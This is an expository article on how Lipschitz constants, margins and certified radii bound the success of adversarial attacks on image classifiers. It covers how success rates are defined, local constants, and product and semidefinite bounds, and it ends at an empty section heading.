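# Lipschitz-based bounds on adversarial attack success in deep networks

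## Attack success, robustness and Lipschitz constants

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes. An attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had classified the object correctly now misclassifies it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after constructing one for every network and every image they tried.

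Running attacks on a classifier shows how often those attacks succeed, but mathematical arguments can also cover attacks that nobody has run. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the output changes slowly, a small change to the input can hardly flip a prediction. Other arguments add the assumption that the data follow Gaussian distributions, and some of them prove that attacks must often succeed. What these results imply about a success rate depends heavily on how one defines the rate.

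### Measuring a small change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all, each scaled here between 0 and 1. A perturbation is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. A norm measures the perturbation's size. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use.

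An attack budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so changing each by 0.007 produces an ℓ2 change of 0.007 × √150,528, or about 2.7.

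A perturbation budget is an imperfect way to limit changes to those too small to matter to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but conceded that none measures human perception perfectly. The definitions below assume that the correct label is the same for every input within the budget.

Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal and knowledge. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. They also separate white-box attackers, who can read the network's weights, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs or must develop their attacks on a substitute network. Unless stated otherwise, attacks here are untargeted.

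### Scores, boundaries and the Lipschitz constant

A classifier's score function computes one number per class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Because the label jumps at this boundary, no classifier with more than one possible answer can have a Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The constant is a property of the score function, which is continuous.

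Formally, the Lipschitz constant L of a function F is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope anywhere on its graph.

A toy classifier labels photographs "day" or "night" from one number, the average brightness x. Its day score minus its night score is g(x) = 4(x − 0.5), so the decision boundary is at x = 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant L is 4. A daytime photograph with brightness 0.8 has g = 1.2. Changing x by some amount can lower g by at most four times that amount, so no change smaller than 1.2 / 4 = 0.3 can flip the label. The guarantee is exact here because the boundary is 0.3 away.

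If the graph is flattened to slope 2 above the boundary but keeps slope 4 below it, L is still 4, but g(0.8) falls to 0.6, and the same division guarantees only 0.15. The boundary is still 0.3 away, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 would fail on this photograph, but the global constant is not enough to prove it. A local Lipschitz constant, computed only over brightness values from 0.5 to 1, equals 2 and recovers the full 0.3. With many inputs and classes, dividing the margin by a multiple of L similarly gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

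Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. They recognized that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but that a large bound does not show that any exist.

High dimension makes tiny changes dangerous, and Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs. If each of the 150,528 weights has size 0.01, an attacker who moves every input by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical effect would be around 0.03. The score's Lipschitz constant L depends on the norm used to measure input changes. It is about 1,505 for ℓ∞ and about 3.9 for ℓ2. Multiplying each constant by the matching budget (0.007 for ℓ∞, 2.7 for ℓ2) gives the same 10.5.

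Trained networks also tolerate random noise much better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% of the images correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Many systems use an encoder network to turn the input into a vector, called its embedding, and a smaller classifier to read the embedding. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested a classifier attached to the frozen image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model. Distances between embeddings differ from distances between images, so a guarantee about embeddings implies nothing about pixels without a Lipschitz constant for the encoder. If that constant is 5, an input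 change of size 0.1 moves the embedding by at most 0.5.

### What counts as a success

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 120 of those 900. To calculate the attack success rate, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues would divide by the 900, to exclude errors the network made without the attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) instead divides the number of successfully perturbed images by the total number of images. In one benchmark, Dong and colleagues divide by correctly classified inputs for untargeted attacks and by all inputs for targeted ones.

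Dividing by all inputs leaves open what to do with the 100 images that were wrong from the start. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count any change of prediction, which could include a switch from one wrong class to another. A single experiment can therefore yield quite different rates:

| What counts as a success | Divided by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer turned into an error | 900 correct images | 13.3% |
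| A correct answer turned into an error | 1,000 images | 12.0% |
| Any wrong answer after the attack | 1,000 images | 22.0% |
| Any change of prediction | 1,000 images | 12.0% to 22.0% |

From here on, attack success rate means the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack within the budget turns into errors, as in the top row. The measured rate comes from running a particular attack. The true rate is what a perfect attacker would achieve by finding an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget.

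The true rate follows from two accuracies. Let N be the number of inputs, C the number that the network classifies correctly, and R the number that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving an input alone is a perturbation of size zero, so the R robust inputs all lie among the C correct ones. Clean accuracy is C/N and robust accuracy is R/N. A perfect attacker succeeds on exactly C − R inputs, which gives

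true attack success rate = (C − R) / C = 1 − R/C = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy.

The formula requires only that C be above zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same identity for measured attacks, with accuracy after the attack in place of robust accuracy. Simply subtracting robust accuracy from 1 gives the same result only when clean accuracy is 100%.

Each attack success rate applies to a single perturbation budget ε. The true rate, which a perfect attacker would achieve, never falls as ε grows, but it may rise faster for one network than for another. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences could change with the budget or the number of attack steps, and they recommend plotting full curves over both.

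Attack success also depends on the number of tries when attackers can try repeatedly and the system's answers vary randomly, as those of many language models do. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a method that works 1% of the time on a given request has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found published comparisons of single-try rates with many-try rates.

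### A bracket around the true rate

Researchers usually cannot compute robust accuracy exactly, because finding the exact distance at which a network first errs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, *LiST*, 2026). Instead, they bound it from above and below. For the upper bound, they run attacks and record empirical robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the network still classifies correctly afterwards. This is an upper bound because a better attack may change some of those predictions. For the lower bound, they compute certified accuracy, the share of all inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of prediction within the budget. They must check correctness separately because the proof shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

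If the proofs are sound, every certified input is robust, and every robust input survives every attack. So

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Dividing by clean accuracy and subtracting from 1 reverses the order:

1 − empirical robust accuracy / clean accuracy ≤ true attack success rate ≤ 1 − certified accuracy / clean accuracy.

If proofs cover 700 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, the bracket runs from 1 − 780/900 = 13.3% to 1 − 700/900 = 22.2%. The attack has broken 120 images, and another 80 are undecided because no attack has broken them and no proof covers them. A stronger attack can raise the lower end, and a sharper proof can lower the upper end. The bracket is exact for these 1,000 images, but for new images from the same source, sampling error adds two or three percentage points at either end.

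Both ends must refer to the same network, images, norm and budget, and use the same denominator. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy over all inputs but survival over correctly classified inputs only, and warns readers of the mismatch. In the example, this mismatch would put 780/900 = 86.7% next to 70% and make an 8-point gap look like 16.7 points. It could also hide false certificates. If only 650 images had survived the attack, at least 50 certificates would have to be false, yet survival would still look higher than certified accuracy, at 650/900 = 72.2% against 70%.

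The names of these measures can also mislead readers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, which is the lower end of the ordering, not the upper.

When certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy have the same denominator, comparing them tests the proofs, because certified accuracy should never be the higher of the two. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and found empirical robust accuracy above certified accuracy at every budget tried. The opposite result would have exposed an error. The observed result is weaker evidence that the proofs are correct, because a weak attack could produce it even if they were wrong.

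### Ceilings, existence and forecasts

A certificate limits the success of every attacker who stays within the budget. In the example, no such attacker can succeed on more than 22.2% of the correctly classified images, whatever their skill, computing power or knowledge of the network. The bound does not cover attackers who exceed the budget or alter the input in a way the norm does not capture.

An upper bound on attack success, such as 22.2%, does not show that any attack exists. Researchers can show that attacks exist by finding them, as with the 120 broken images, or by proving a theorem that assumes something about the data and concludes that every classifier of a given kind must have adversarial examples. Both methods give only a lower bound on the true rate, so a lower bound of 13.3% is compatible with a true rate of 20%.

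People who ask for an attack success rate often want a forecast of what a particular attacker will achieve, which neither bound supplies. A real attacker can fall below the lower bound by being worse than the attack that established it. Djilani and colleagues report that LGV, an attack that builds its perturbations on a substitute network, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended model and 2.17% against a model with a defence from 2020. Another black-box attack, BASES, succeeded 1.26% of the time against the most robust models, and 12.55% against the same models when the attacker used better-defended substitutes.

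Treating a low measured success rate as an upper bound is the more serious mistake. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks more robust, reduced the success rate of then-known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images.

The true rate also counts adversarial examples regardless of how hard they are to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, adversarial examples can exist that no efficient attacker will find. In their simplest construction, each input carries a short digital signature, and the classifier refuses to answer if the signature does not match. An attacker who alters the rest of the input must forge a new signature. A nearby adversarial example exists, but finding it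 may mean trying every possible signature, which an efficient attacker cannot do. In a second construction, the classifier cannot refuse to answer. Efficient attackers still cause almost no errors, while attackers with unlimited time raise the error rate to about one half.

Garg and colleagues left open whether practical image classifiers could gain such protection. Ordinary classifiers lack it against an attacker who can read the weights. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, that step raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

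## How a Lipschitz constant limits attack success

The division in the day-or-night example works for any two-class classifier that uses the sign of a single score. The predicted class cannot change within a distance of |score|/L from the input. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this in two lines. With more classes, an attacker can lower the correct class's score and raise another class's score at the same time, so the division needs an extra factor.

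### From a margin to a certified radius

Let F(x) be the network's list of scores at an input x, and let M be the margin, which is positive because the network classifies x correctly. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of F, so that the ℓ2 distance between two lists of scores is at most L times the ℓ2 distance between their inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that an attacker cannot change the prediction by adding a perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm smaller than M/(√2·L).

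1. Pick any rival class. The perturbation changes the correct class's score by some amount u and the rival's score by some amount v. These are two entries in the list of score changes, whose total length is at most L·‖δ‖, so √(u² + v²) ≤ L·‖δ‖.
2. Before the attack, the correct score led the rival's by at least M. Afterwards it leads by at least M + u − v, which is no less than M − (|u| + |v|).
3. For any two numbers, |u| + |v| ≤ √2·√(u² + v²). Combined with the first step, this gives |u| + |v| ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖.
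4. The remaining lead is therefore at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < M/(√2·L). This holds for every rival, so the correct class still has the highest score.

The factor √2 arises because L limits the combined movement of all the scores. The attacker does best by splitting that movement evenly, lowering the correct score by L·‖δ‖/√2 and raising the rival's by the same amount, which shrinks the lead by √2·L·‖δ‖. If each score could move by the full L·‖δ‖ independently, the lead could shrink by 2L·‖δ‖. No factor smaller than √2 would be safe for every network. For example, a network with one input x and the two scores x/√2 and −x/√2 has L = 1 and, for positive x, a margin of √2·x. Its decision boundary is at zero, exactly margin/√2 away.

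Some designs limit each score separately to a Lipschitz constant of 1 but set no tighter limit on the full list of scores. For these, the radius is the lead divided by 2, as Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*. Knowing the network's last layer can also give a larger radius. If that layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum, and everything before it is 1-Lipschitz, then the lead over a rival class shrinks, per unit of input change, by at most the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) divides the lead over each rival by that distance and takes the smallest result as the radius. The smallest result may not come from the runner-up. For example, a lead of 0.30 over the runner-up with weight vectors 1.0 apart gives 0.30, while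 a lead of 0.36 over another class with weight vectors 1.5 apart gives 0.24.

With L = 1 and the general formula, a margin of 0.34 gives a certified radius of 0.34/√2, or about 0.24. Certifying an image at a budget of ε = 36/255, about 0.141, requires a margin above √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.34 is therefore safe at that budget, but the bound doesn't establish whether an image with a margin of 0.15 is safe.

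### From one input to a success rate

Every input with a margin above √2·L·ε stays correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. Any input that the network gets wrong under attack must therefore have a smaller margin. That includes inputs that were wrong from the start, whose margins are zero or negative. Taking shares of the whole population gives

share of all inputs wrong under attack ≤ P(M ≤ √2·L·ε),

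where P is the probability that a randomly drawn input has such a margin. Brau and colleagues write the same result from the other side in *Lipschitz Thinking*: certified accuracy equals P(M > √2·L·ε).

Clean accuracy is P(M > 0), so the earlier limit of 1 − certified accuracy / clean accuracy becomes

true attack success rate ≤ 1 − P(M > √2·L·ε) / P(M > 0) = P(0 < M ≤ √2·L·ε) / P(M > 0).

This is the share of correctly classified inputs whose margin is too small for the proof to cover. The table applies both bounds to a hypothetical 1-Lipschitz network that classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly.

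| Budget ε | Margin needed | Images above that margin | Wrong under attack, at most | Attack success rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.20 | 700 | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| 72/255 | 0.40 | 520 | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| 108/255 | 0.60 | 350 | 65.0% | 61.1% |

Running the network once on each image gives all the margins, and the margins give a limit on attack success for every budget, so there is no need to run an attack.

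The proof applies to one input at a time and uses only the Lipschitz inequality, so the comparison of shares holds for any data distribution, Gaussian or not, including a fixed list of 1,000 images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) likewise derives its guarantee from Lipschitz continuity alone, using local constants. The distribution affects how many margins fall below the threshold, but one can count them. Assuming a shape for the distribution is useful for calculating their share from a few parameters instead of counting.

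### What the bound assumes

The number used for L must be at least as large as the real constant. If the real constant is 2 and someone uses 1, a margin of 0.34 appears to guarantee a radius of 0.24 when the theorem supports only 0.12. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a value that is safe but often far too large, while sampling slopes can give a value that is too small.

The certificate's norm must also match the attack's. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general certificate for an ℓp norm, in which the divisor is 2^(1−1/p)·L, or √2·L for ℓ2 and 2·L for ℓ∞. L must be the constant for the same norm. A radius in one norm can be nearly useless in another. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by the same amount produces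 an ℓ2 change about 55 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.24 therefore guarantees safety only up to an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.0043, roughly one step of an 8-bit image file. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could move the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about seven times the radius.

The certified radius depends on the units of the input. Many systems rescale pixel values before the network receives them. If that step multiplies every value by 4, a network with L = 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 4 with respect to the original pixels, so its certified radius is a quarter as large when measured in the original pixel values.

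The attacker must also stay within ε. Even a slight camera rotation can exceed ε because it moves every pixel, which can make a very large ℓ2 change that a person would hardly notice.

The last assumption is that the test data represent the inputs the system will receive in use. The radius for a single input does not depend on this. An operator can compute it for any new input from the gap between the two highest scores, without knowing the label, and the answer will not change within that distance. The success rate, however, is an estimate from a sample. If a deployed camera takes darker pictures than those in the test set, and the network's margins on dark pictures are smaller, the limit of 22.2% no longer applies.

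### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by 10 changes no prediction, so every attack works as well as before. The margin and the Lipschitz constant L both grow tenfold, and the certified radius stays the same because it depends only on their ratio.

A small Lipschitz constant alone therefore does not make a network robust. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and the same vulnerability to attack. The paper was responding to the complaint that 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to classify well. To show how little the constraint restricts the possible answers, the researchers trained such a network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, using randomly assigned labels, and it reached 99.96% accuracy.

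A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, the margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. This drop implies that the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The other network was 1-Lipschitz and had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. Dividing ResNet-56's scores by its Lipschitz constant puts the two networks on the same scale and leaves ResNet-56 with a margin of at most 0.10, compared with 0.34 for the 1-Lipschitz network.

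The data limit how large the ratio can be. If two inputs with different labels lie a distance c apart, a classifier that labels both correctly has a boundary between them, and at least one of the two is within c/2 of it. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that a score function can reach this limit. If all data points with opposite labels are at least c apart, a score that equals +1 or −1 at each point can have a Lipschitz constant of 2/c, which gives every point a radius of c/2. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves a similar result with local Lipschitz constants for a whole data distribution whose classes are separated. Both theorems show only that such functions exist. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant* also reports that the training methods of its time gave poor certificates even on the training data,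 which suggests that they failed to find these functions.

### A constant for one neighbourhood

To keep a steep region far away from shrinking an input's certified radius, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used a local constant for each input. Choose a distance R. For each rival class, let K(R) be the steepest slope, anywhere within R of the input, of the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The prediction cannot change within

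the smaller of R and (lead over the rival) / K(R),

taking the rival that gives the lowest value. The √2 disappears because K(R) already describes the difference between two scores.

The Lipschitz constant must hold throughout the ball of radius R around the input, including at points that resemble no real image, so the slope at the input is not enough. The guarantee cannot extend beyond R, because the network may be much steeper there. Suppose a two-class score equals 0.3 at x = 0.8, with a slope of 0.5 between 0.7 and 0.9 and a slope of 10 below 0.7. With R = 0.1, dividing the score by the slope of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.6, which is too large because the score reaches zero at x = 0.675, only 0.125 away. Capping the radius at R reduces it to 0.1, where the guarantee is true.

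One can choose the R that gives the largest guarantee. In the second version of the brightness example, the score was 0.6 at x = 0.8, and its slope was 2 above the boundary at 0.5 and 4 below it. Choosing R = 0.2 guarantees 0.2, and R = 0.3 guarantees the full distance to the boundary, 0.3. Choosing R = 0.4 includes part of the steeper region, which reduces the guarantee to 0.6/4 = 0.15.

Setting R = ε bounds the success rate at budget ε. A correctly classified input is safe at that budget if the score of its correct class exceeds every other class's score by more than K(ε)·ε. The share of correctly classified inputs that fail this test is an upper limit on the true attack success rate.

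Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so its global Lipschitz constant would be large because of changes that are irrelevant to most inputs. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They derived these bounds only for kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation required grows quickly with depth.

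Even good local constants leave a gap between the radius they give and the smallest perturbation an attack finds. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared radii based on estimated local constants with the successful perturbations found by the DeepFool attack. The perturbations were about 1.8 times as large as the radii on an ordinary network, and 1.15 times as large on a network they trained to have large margins relative to L. Both figures are rough, because the estimates are lower bounds on the local constants and DeepFool can miss smaller perturbations.

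### Three meanings of "Lipschitz"

The certificate needs a Lipschitz score function, one whose value changes slowly as the input changes. Papers on adversarial examples also use "Lipschitz" for two other properties, but neither is enough for the certificate.

A function has a Lipschitz gradient if its slope changes slowly from place to place. The score 1000x has the same slope everywhere, so its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the score itself has a constant of 1,000 and gives tiny certified radii. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) assumes a Lipschitz gradient to prove lower bounds on attack success, rather than upper bounds. If the score is steep at an input and stays steep nearby, an attacker who follows the slope will reach the boundary.

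"Lipschitz" can also describe the shape of the decision boundary. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025) considers boundaries that are graphs of functions, with the classifier giving one answer at or above the graph and the other below it. If the function is Lipschitz, the boundary's steepness is limited, but this doesn't determine how close the data are to the boundary.

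A small Lipschitz constant for the decision boundary does not by itself limit attack success. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at height 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, and every input of one class lies at height 0.501 and every input of the other at 0.499. The classifier labels every input correctly, but an attacker with any budget above 0.001 can push every input across the boundary, so the true attack success rate is 100%. The score certificate correctly gives a radius of 0.001, because the score, height minus 0.5, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a value of ±0.001 at every input.

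An input's distance from the decision boundary determines whether an attack succeeds. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) equates this distance with the size of the smallest successful perturbation. *Minimax learning rates* accordingly has a separate condition on the margin between the data and the boundary. A limit on the share of data within ε of the boundary would bound attack success even without a smoothness condition.

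A jagged boundary does no harm if the data are far from it. The Lipschitz constant limits the slope of the score on either side of the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a boundary shaped like the fourth stage of a Koch snowflake, a curve with ever smaller spikes.

### When the certificate is exact

The two-class certificate is exact when the score falls at its maximum rate along the entire shortest path to the boundary. If the score falls more slowly anywhere on that path, the boundary is farther away than the certificate guarantees. The score that always falls at the maximum rate is the signed distance function, which is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An optimal attack on it is easy to compute, because a single gradient step toward the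 boundary, with length equal to the score's absolute value, lands on the nearest boundary point.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues extend the idea to many classes. In a signed distance classifier, the difference between any two scores is the signed distance to the boundary between those two classes. The margin of a correctly classified input then equals the size of the smallest successful perturbation, with no factor of √2, because the score differences are 1-Lipschitz. The share of correctly classified inputs with a margin of at most ε is therefore the true attack success rate, rather than an upper bound on it.

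*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that any classifier with a Lipschitz score function could in principle have such exact certificates without changing its predictions. The proof replaces the predicted class's score with the input's distance to the decision boundary and sets all other scores to zero, so the margin equals that distance. The difference between any two scores remains 1-Lipschitz because a straight line between two inputs with different labels must cross the boundary, so their distances to it cannot add up to more than the line's length. A loose certificate is therefore caused by the score function, and another score function with the same boundary would make it exact. However, building the replacement requires the distance from each input to the boundary, which is the hard computation that certificates are meant to avoid.

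Brau, Rossolini and colleagues looked for networks whose margin is close to the input's true distance from the decision boundary. They proved that if the difference between two scores is smooth and has a slope of exactly 1 in a region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near that boundary. The only smooth functions with slope 1 throughout the whole space are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant, which are too simple to classify photographs well. Their networks therefore have slope 1 except at some points where the slope changes abruptly. The signed distance to a circle has the same property, since its slope is 1 everywhere except at the centre, where its direction changes abruptly. The networks' margin is always a valid certified radius, but it can fall short of the true distance when the input is far from the boundary.

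## Computing the constant: loose bounds and unsafe estimates

A Lipschitz certificate requires a value for L. Overestimating L only weakens the guarantee, but underestimating it can make the guarantee false. Both errors are common and can be large.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A typical network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The activation is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry is a neuron, and a neuron is on when its value is positive. While the same neurons stay on, the network's scores are weighted sums of the inputs, so their slope doesn't change. The input space therefore splits into regions, one for each pattern of on and off neurons, and L is the steepest slope in any region.

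A network with 1,536 hidden neurons, small by current standards, has 2^1,536 possible activation patterns, a number with 463 digits. Many of these may never occur, but no known method finds the steepest region efficiently in every case. The exact algorithms that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) reviews all take exponential time. For networks of useful size, people compute an upper bound instead.

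### Multiplying the layers' norms

The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on L. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive it for ReLU networks along these lines:

1. Suppose two inputs to the first layer are a distance d apart. The constant vector cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so the matrix leaves them at most ‖W₁‖·d apart.
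2. ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so it never moves two vectors farther apart.
3. The second layer therefore receives two vectors at most ‖W₁‖·d apart and can stretch that distance by at most ‖W₂‖. Continuing through all K layers gives L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_K‖.

The product bound takes little compute, but it can be very loose. Suppose the first layer is diag(3, 0.1), which triples the first entry of a vector and divides the second by ten, and the next layer is diag(0.1, 3), which does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product bound is 9. Together, however, they multiply both entries by 0.3, so the true constant is 0.3, with or without a ReLU between them. For an image with a margin of 0.34, the certified radius is 0.80 with the true constant and 0.027 with the product bound.

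The product equals L only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU zeroes any part of it. Small mismatches compound with depth. If the product overstates the stretching by a factor of 1.5 per layer, then over 20 layers it overstates L by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor. At 1.1 per layer, the factor is still 6.7.

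Errors in the layer norms compound in the same way. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this and a similar shortcut on small image and tabular classifiers. The shortcuts overstated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 and the product of the norms by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, which would leave no input certified.

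How much the slack matters depends on how the network was trained. GloRo, a method by Leino and colleagues, trains networks to have margins that are large relative to the product bound. Tobler and colleagues used it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and certified 95.74% of the test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. The attacks they ran failed on only another 1.72% of the images, which the bound had not certified. On a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, with a budget of 0.141, the product bound certified 46.1% of the images and attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4%, which left 20.5% undecided. Murray takes this larger gap as a sign that the bound is loose for this network.

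Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the available numerical bounds vacuous for ordinary networks, which are trained without regard to the product, in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. A tighter bound would be of limited help, because the constant itself can be large. For the ResNet-56 classifier that Brau and colleagues plotted, L is at least about 100. Even if L were exactly 100, certifying an image at a budget of 36/255 would require a margin of about 20, about twice the network's margin of 10.2 at the plotted image. A useful global certificate would require a different network as well as a better bound, so the designs in the next section control the constant during training.

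### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP is a method that tightens the product bound by keeping track of individual neurons. Take any two inputs, and let u be the resulting change in the value that enters a neuron's ReLU and v the change in the value that leaves it. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and u, and v(u − v) is never negative. The weight matrices determine each layer's u from the previous layer's v. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which one can choose a non-negative multiplier λ for each neuron such that

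L²·‖input change‖² − ‖output change‖² ≥ the sum over all neurons of λ·v(u − v)

whatever values the changes take. The right side is never negative, so the left side cannot be negative either, and L is a valid upper bound.

The inequality holds exactly when a certain matrix built from the weights and the multipliers has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that this condition is convex in the multipliers and L². Finding the smallest L is therefore a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve without getting stuck at a poor solution.

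In the diagonal example, LipSDP gives 0.3, the true value. It also gives the true value for a network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each layer of that network has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. Let x change by d, and let v₁ and v₂ be the changes in the two neurons' outputs. With L = 1 and both multipliers set to 2, the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by (d − v₁ + v₂)², which is never negative, so LipSDP certifies a constant of 1.

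LipSDP loses its advantage over the product bound when one sign changes. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its constant is 1, but both methods give 2. LipSDP's inequalities treat each neuron separately, so they allow both neurons to respond fully to the same change in x, even though one is off whenever the other is on.

The main obstacle to using LipSDP on large networks is the amount of computation and memory it needs. Its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. For the CIFAR-10 network above, with 3,072 inputs and 1,536 hidden neurons, that makes 4,608 rows and about 21 million entries, and the solver has to process the matrix repeatedly. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the resulting program as demanding in computation and memory for deep networks, and reviews less demanding variants. Among these,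 EP-LipSDP recasts the problem as an optimization over eigenvalues and keeps the same bound, and ECLipsE works through the network in smaller pieces.

### Bounds for one neighbourhood

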